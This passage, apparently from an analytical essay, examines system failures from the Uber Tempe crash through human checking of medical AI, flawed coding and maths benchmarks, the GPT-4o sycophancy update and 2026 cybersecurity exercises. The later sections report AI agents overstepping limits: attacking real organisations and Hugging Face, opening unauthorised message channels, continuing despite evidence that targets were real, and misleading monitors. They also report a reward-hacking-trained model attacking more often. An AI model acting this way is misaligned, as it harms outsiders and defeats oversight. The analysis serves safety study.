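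Courts assign fault, although the NTSB states that it does not. After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the vehicle's operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's argument doesn't make the operator blameless. She had completed a three-week training course, her job was to watch the road, and the company's rules prohibited using a phone. Still, Uber caught 18 operators with their phones even though it rarely checked, so other operators were evidently tempted too. She can be responsible for breaking the rule while Uber is responsible for relying on her compliance to prevent a death.

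The same habit of stopping at the last person affects statistics. The NTSB, in testimony to the US Senate about the crash, linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. A driver's mistake is usually one of the last events before a crash, so an inquiry that stops there will nearly always find human error. Such figures, which people often use to argue for automated cars, can't show how many of those deaths a better junction or automatic braking would also have prevented.

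### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from changing one part of a system at a time and then several together. A factory could prepare a flawed and a corrected version of each of four parts (the target, labels, threshold and display), which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. It could run all the models on data from the same past year and have engineers respond to the resulting alarms in a simulation. If correcting the labels prevented most of the missed breakdowns in every combination of the other three parts, the data-quality researchers would be right about that factory.

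The combinations would also show whether the faults act separately or together. In the earlier example, halving the system's misses saves 7 pumps and so does halving the engineer's. If the faults acted separately, doing both would save 14. But because a breakdown gets through only when both miss it, doing both leaves

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.35 = 3.5$$

breakdowns a year, a saving of 10.5. The gap between the sum of the separate savings and the joint saving indicates how far it makes sense to speak of separate causes. When Sculley's rule applies, as with the better log and the old threshold, a repair could even make things worse until the builders make a second one.

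To find the most common cause of failure across many organisations, investigators would need a random sample of failures, full access to the data, settings and records of what operators saw, and permission to list several causes for each case. They would also need to examine systems that had the same flaws and did not fail. Uber's test cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and operators often met jaywalkers. Records of how often operators had to brake for pedestrians would have shown how dangerous the software was long before then.

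## Whether human checking catches the machine's errors

Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to catch its software's mistakes, and hospitals and banks use similar arrangements. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Defenders of oversight argue that a competent reviewer has information the machine lacks and makes different mistakes, so she will correct its errors. Critics reply that people tend to adopt the machine's errors and overrule it when it is right, in which case the check costs money and adds little safety. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that radiologists and software will catch each other's errors, but cites recent studies that cast doubt on it.

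### When a pair can beat both of its members

Suppose the engineer and a model each judge whether 100 pumps need a new bearing, and each is right on 80 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64 pumps (0.8 × 0.8 of the total) and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time.

The engineer has the last word. If she sides with the right answer in a share $t$ of the disagreements, the number of pumps the pair gets right is

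$$64 + 32t$$

| How she settles disagreements | $t$ | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong answer three times in four | 25% | 72 |
| Always keeps her own answer, or always takes the model's | 50% | 80 |
| Picks the right answer three times in four | 75% | 88 |
| Always picks the right answer | 100% | 96 |

The engineer and the model also need to make different mistakes. If both rely on the same vibration sensor, they might both be right about 76 of 100 pumps and both wrong about 16. They would then disagree about only 8, and picking the right answer every time they disagreed would bring the number correct to only 84.

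A better model makes the engineer's job harder. She can catch every error she is able to recognize and still make the result worse if she overrules the model too often when it is right. Suppose that, out of 100 pumps, the model is right about 90 and she is still right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right about 72, only the model is right about 18, and only she is right about 8. If she corrects the model on all 8 but also overrules it on 9 of the 18, the pair is right about 89 pumps, one fewer than the model alone.

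### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

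Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%.

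People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test it. The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

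Trials with doctors and language models have produced a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 could plausibly have done anything from lowering the doctors' scores by 4 points to raising them by 8, so a modest benefit is possible. Perhaps the doctors dismissed good suggestions or asked poor questions, but nobody measured that.

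*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that two later randomized trials were more favourable. Doctors did better with a language model than with conventional resources, but doctors using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that show how such a result comes about. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

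In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%), and the physicians ended up right in 141 (64%). The counts imply that CORA's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time overall, so the physicians would have done even better by always copying it. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the improvement might have come from reconsidering.

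### When the advice is wrong

Averages like these combine results from good and bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) separated the two in an experiment that Sánchez describes. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a category for each of 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. The product did not exist, and the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

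Radiologists reading mammograms were less accurate when the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience gave readers better protection against the software's errors in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed scans on which software had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the software and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

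Software can mislead people by failing to flag a problem, too. Sánchez also reviews an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when working unaided but only 39% when working with the AI.

Training doesn't reliably stop people from missing the machine's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage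 points after adjustment. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

People may be bad at discounting advice, whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

Defenders of checking can object that these experiments include far more errors than good software makes. In a randomized trial of lung pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

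A rough calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose good advice raises a radiologist's accuracy by 10 points. Wrong advice cost the very experienced readers of mammograms about 37 points. If the advice is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, they break even when

$$10(1-e) = 37e$$

which gives an $e$ of about 21%. For the inexperienced readers, who lost 60 points, the figure is about 14%. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, enough to harm both groups on this assumption, while an error rate of 2.3% would leave both well ahead. The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. Readers often fail to catch errors, and a system that makes few of them can still help. But then the low error rate deserves most of the credit, and the patients behind those few errors get little protection from the check.

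### Why a better model did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a problem closer to too little trust in the machine than too much. They had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays with or without an AI model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the model never saw. They scored each answer by its agreement with the pooled opinion of five senior specialists.

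The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the model's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history did help, and brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. So the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked, as defenders of oversight would expect, but they combined it badly with the model's predictions.

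The predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, which the average does not show. Uncertain predictions should not harm someone who weighs evidence correctly, because she can always ignore a prediction that is uninformative.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. In simplified form, it is

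$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b \log R + d \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's own probability that the patient has the condition, and $p$ is her probability after seeing the prediction. $R$ is the factor by which she thinks the prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would have $b$ and $d$ equal to 1, and her $R$ would reflect only what the prediction adds to what she already knows.

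The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists gave the model's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. They also treated that evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

For example, suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, and a shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist raise her estimate to 50%. The model detects the same shadow and also reports 50%. She has learned nothing new, so the correct $R$ is 1. But if she counts the shadow twice, by treating the model's rise from 20% to 50% as separate evidence, she will use an $R$ of 4, because the odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1. Even with the low weight of 0.26, this multiplies her odds by about 1.43 and raises her estimate from 50% to 59%.

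The experiment used an older model that takes only images as input, and a newer one might have changed the averages. But double counting doesn't depend on the model's age, and it could happen wherever a person and a machine look at the same evidence.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Sánchez reports that in Sweden's completed MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support did better in real screening than radiologists without it. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, where two radiologists read each mammogram.

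| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers surfacing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result met the researchers' standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

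The trial divided the work differently from most of the experiments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the examinations by risk and gave the radiologists decision support as they read. One radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, so at least one person looked at every image. Sánchez thinks AI helps more when it points to a specific spot, because a reader can check the spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. This explanation fits the evidence, but no trial has compared the two kinds of output directly.

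MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so its results do not measure how often radiologists corrected the software. The results could have been good even if radiologists had followed the software every time, provided the software itself was good. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone. It therefore supports the claim that people and AI can work well together more strongly than the claim that people catch the AI's mistakes.

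In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway their first judgements. The AI served as a third reader, and if its risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The people at the conference still had to decide which reader to believe, but this arrangement did better than conventional double reading.

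Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening saves lives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. But MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, and some small cancers grow too slowly to cause harm.

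### Explanations, stated uncertainty and deciding first

Having an AI explain its answers does not reliably help people catch its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference on average between systems that gave explanations and systems that did not. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a likely reason: explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Specialists can misread explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using tools designed to show how a model works, and found that many trusted the charts too much and few could accurately describe what they showed. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what had influenced the AI did not reverse the loss of accuracy.

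Explanations seemed to help in one recent experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses gave smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

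Part of that advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it listed five diagnoses, its first choice was right in 65%. An analysis that adjusted for these differences still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit. The reasoning also didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They followed about 30% of them when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw only a diagnosis. They followed wrong advice most often when they saw the list, accepting its first choice at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

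Citations can also persuade physicians to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Chanda and colleagues found that when physicians were wrong and CORA was right, 76.9% switched to CORA's answer if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% if they did not. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, 8 out of 23 kept their answer if they thought a citation supported CORA's, compared with 23 out of 25 if they did not. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. A citation helps readers only if they can tell whether the source supports the claim.

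Displaying the machine's confidence has also helped little. It made no significant difference in the pooled experiments, and the radiologists who double counted the AI's evidence did so even though they saw its exact probabilities. Its uncertain predictions made their judgements worse. A display might work better if it showed how much the prediction adds to the reader's own judgement, but the system would first need data on that judgement.

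Making people decide before they see the AI's advice is more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that forced people to think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but that early AI suggestions made them more vulnerable.

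Other evidence suggests that deciding first has a limited effect. CORA's users always answered first, and they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. In one of the later trials with doctors, by Everett and colleagues, some saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought without the machine, which is needed to tell agreement from copying.

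### Loss of skill

A person can correct a machine only if she can still do the job. Endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, now often use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software helps while it is on. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

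Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

Sánchez accepts this as an early warning but not as proof that skills decayed. The study wasn't randomized, so differences between the two periods in patients, season or clinic routines may have contributed to the drop. For example, if doctors used the software for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The study also can't show whether the drop lasted, and Sánchez searched for other direct evidence of lost skill and found none.

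Taken at face value, the two results imply that the software raises adenoma detection by about 14 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall if they used it in at least 30% of examinations. But this comparison leaves out the doctor's role as a check on the software. An endoscopist who has stopped searching for herself will also miss the growths that the software misses, as the breast-screening readers did.

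### When to keep the human check

Human checking works, as its defenders claim, when the checker is at least as good as the machine, has information it lacks, and can easily test its output. An engineer who can touch a bearing to feel whether it is hot meets the last two conditions. The critics are right when the machine is better than the checker, both see the same evidence, and the only way to test an answer is to redo the work. Many uses of language models for diagnosis meet these conditions, so requiring a human to sign off on the result does little for the patient.

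In that situation, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI instead of having both work on each one. They used their experimental data to work out who should handle each X-ray, given the model's prediction. When a missed diagnosis would be very harmful, their best plan sends 51% of cases to a radiologist, who in most of them doesn't see the prediction. Compared with sending every case to radiologists, the plan would lead to fewer harmful mistakes and cut spending on their time by about half. The researchers calculated this plan for one condition and did not try it in a clinic, where radiologists might behave differently once they knew the AI had already taken the easy cases.

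The factory can find out which side is right about its own engineer. She writes down her judgement of each pump before she sees the model's, and a mechanic opens every pump on which they disagree. If she sides with the right answer in 24 of 32 disagreements, her $t$ is 75%, with a standard error of about 8 points. That would be good evidence that she adds something to a model no better than herself. With a model that is right 90% of the time, she would need to be right in more than 69% of the disagreements to match it, and 32 pumps would be too few to tell whether she does.

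## Whether more capable models need less careful specification

The factory's model can only turn sensor readings into a score, so people have to supply everything else about the task. A general-purpose language model already contains a good deal of information about pumps, maintenance and what factory managers usually want. Optimists expect that as such models improve, builders will need less care in stating a task and preparing the data. Sceptics reply that the same four causes of failure will turn up in new places, such as the instructions people write for a model, the rewards they train it with and the tests they judge it by.

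### What a better model can work out for itself

A general model needs few examples of a task because it has already learned about things like worn bearings elsewhere. It can often guess what a vague request means, and ask when it can't. It can also check the material it receives for mistakes. A model trained on line C's labels would log filter changes as breakdowns, as the supervisor did. A language model that read his written entries might notice that "filter changed, pump running" doesn't describe a breakdown, and ask the managers whether to count it.

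OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that looked for mistakes in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test with 731 public tasks taken from the history of software projects. In each task, a model must change a program, and hidden tests check the result. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. Software agents investigated these repeatedly, running the tests and studying earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each suspect task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

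The agents, with a researcher's help, found about four fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a task the agents flagged. The two reviews weren't fully independent, though, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. They also looked only at tasks the filter picked out, so the figures don't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

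A second example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The optimists are therefore right that AI models can help find many errors that experts have missed.

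The programming audit makes it fairly clear that models can handle only some vague requests. A model can often fill a gap in a request by reading nearby code and following the project's conventions, but it can't work out a requirement that isn't recorded anywhere it can look.

### Tests that reject right answers

Test writers often leave out such requirements. In 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

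In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the hidden tests required details that were not in the request. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct program that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these 82 would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the test may have caused part of that slowdown.

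Some models passed the unfair tests, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, it referred to the finished software's published release notes, which mention a setting that the request left out. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of published problems or their solutions, a form of leakage. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation too after the later audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

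The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. That is possible because a broken task can also be too easy. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers thought the main fault was that the tests let incomplete work pass.

Correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. But when the same model scores higher on the corrected problems, the increase doesn't reflect a change in the model.

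Faulty items distort the scores of strong models much more than those of weak ones. Let $a$ be the share of items a model would get right on a sound test, and $q$ the share of items that reject every right answer. The measured score is $a(1-q)$. Of the failures on record, the share that were really right answers is

$$\frac{aq}{1 - a(1-q)}$$

The table gives the results when $q$ is 30%.

| True ability | Measured score | Failures that were right answers |
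|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 35% | 23% |
| 95% | 66.5% | 85% |

Developers of the weakest model lose little by ignoring faults in the test, because nearly all of that model's recorded failures are real. But these faults cause most of the strongest model's recorded failures, so its developers might conclude that progress has stalled or that the model is too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI says it uses such scores when deciding how to deploy its models safely.

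### Reward signals and the GPT-4o update

A capable model can interpret a badly written prompt sensibly. But developers also specify the task through reward signals, the scores they give a model's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well, so a mistake in the reward becomes part of the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a mistake. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

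The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval is often a useful proxy for a good answer, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

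Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that seem safe alone can still cause a fault together. To use invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 higher. With any one of them added, the honest answer still leads by 0.18. With all three added, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training begins to favour it. This example is simplified, since not all of OpenAI's changes were reward signals.

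Before release, the combined model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The tests required for release didn't measure sycophancy, although researchers at the company had been discussing the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

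OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". Users in the trial judged answers in much the same way as the users whose approval had become a reward, so their favourable response was weak evidence that the reward was sound. The experts' impressions were vaguer but came from a different source.

By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

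The episode supports the sceptics. The reward was a poor statement of the task, its weight was badly set, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were flawed data, and managers misread the tests. Greater capability would not have prevented any of these errors, and a model that understood people better might have flattered them more subtly. However, OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

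### Test exercises that reached real organisations

In 2026, set-up errors in several tests led AI models to attack outsiders. Developers give a model hacking exercises, usually with its normal safeguards switched off, to test whether it could help criminals. The model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

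Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither had checked every route to the internet. Staff had also underestimated the danger of an exercise in which everything was supposed to be fictional, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. The company found the first three incidents in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs, but it missed the fourth in that review. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

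OpenAI's incident was larger. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes agents that were taking hacking tests and were mostly supposed to work separately and without unrestricted internet access. They found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no one had assigned it as a target. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message channel and about 700 had taken part in activity involving Hugging Face.

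Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters in a test of what models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Scientific American reports that some of the prompts were misconfigured and that the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test as it ran.

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe behaviour that follows an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a bad configuration. A weak model would probably get stuck at such an error and so do little harm. They point out that agents built on the best current models keep looking for another way to finish the task. A mistake that used to end a test can now lead to behaviour that the test's designers never considered.

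### Human failure or a model that ignored its limits

Many security experts blame the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on the people who ran the tests. Those interviewed for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026) traced the incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in his field would consider Anthropic's error sloppy (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). He said security firms routinely study dangerous software in isolation, and people expect them to make sure the isolation works. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise reports that experts think familiar security measures can largely control the risks.

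This reading also keeps responsibility with the companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), ethicists worry that firms will escape accountability by blaming "rogue" algorithms.

At first, Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. In its July report, the company reasoned that Claude had been told it was offline, so it mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic partly reversed this view in a longer assessment published after August. It now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

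The most worrying evidence comes from Mythos 5, which published harmful code on a public software site. 15 outside systems ran the code. During the run, the model described only about 1% of the evidence it met as a sign that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, those copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the code, they gave it stronger evidence that the setting was real. It then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as without the added evidence. It stopped using its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative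 in 22% of replays.

Unstated scope can't fully explain that behaviour or what happened in the British test. Scientific American reports that agents in that test sometimes exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise, and continued.

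Still, a clearer task statement would probably have helped. In replays of the run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before its next action, but it stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run contained 1,881 actions, so an instruction at the start would soon have been many turns back. However, the model had already chosen a harmful course when it read these reminders, and a limit might work better if the model read it before making a plan.

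Both readings pass the test used for the Tempe crash, because working isolation would have prevented the harm, and so would a model that stopped when it had good reason to think its target was real. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the OpenAI case.

Anthropic's change of mind also shows a new way to misread results. In July, its staff relied heavily on what the model had written about its own situation, and they now think they shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. An automated monitor made a similar mistake. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers showed it only the actions. An operator who reads only an agent's account of its work can mistake a confident explanation for verification. Most of this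 evidence comes from Anthropic, which used AI models to grade many of the results. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

### Errors that capability removes and errors it makes more costly

Newer Claude models did better when Anthropic recreated parts of these incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. On other tasks, where models could try to leave a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

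Capability alone doesn't explain this improvement. The internal research model in one of the incidents was about as capable as Mythos 5, yet it stopped once it realised that its target was real. Replays suggest that this was partly luck. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain much of the difference. Training now includes tasks that the model can't legitimately complete, and on these the model is rewarded only for accepting failure.

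Rewarding a model for cheating on a programming exercise may make it more dangerous on a different task. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that version attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that flawed rewards are what went wrong with Mythos 5.

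A more capable model avoids errors when it can find the missing information, for example in a project's code or the shift log. If only the managers know which systems are off limits, the model has to ask them, and that helps only if someone is there to answer. The Claude runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human replies.

A wrong aim does more harm as the system gets better at pursuing it. Suppose the factory lets an agent schedule services and tells it to reduce unplanned stoppages. The factory has 100 breakdowns a year, and each stops production for 10 hours, so it loses 1,000 hours in total. Each planned service stops production for one hour. A weak agent finds 50 useful services that prevent 20 breakdowns, so the factory loses 800 hours to breakdowns and 50 to services. A stronger agent schedules a service for all 200 pumps every two weeks, which prevents 95 breakdowns. The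 factory then loses only 50 hours to breakdowns, but it loses about 5,000 hours to services. Unplanned stoppages fall by 95%, but total lost production rises to about five times the original 1,000 hours.

As optimists would expect, a capable model might realise that no manager wants this and ask before booking the services. But if its developers had rewarded it only for reducing unplanned stoppages, training would have favoured booking the services without asking. If the managers had told the agent to reduce total hours lost, the weaker agent's plan would have beaten the stronger one's by 4,200 hours.

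## Which safeguards to apply, and what shows that they work

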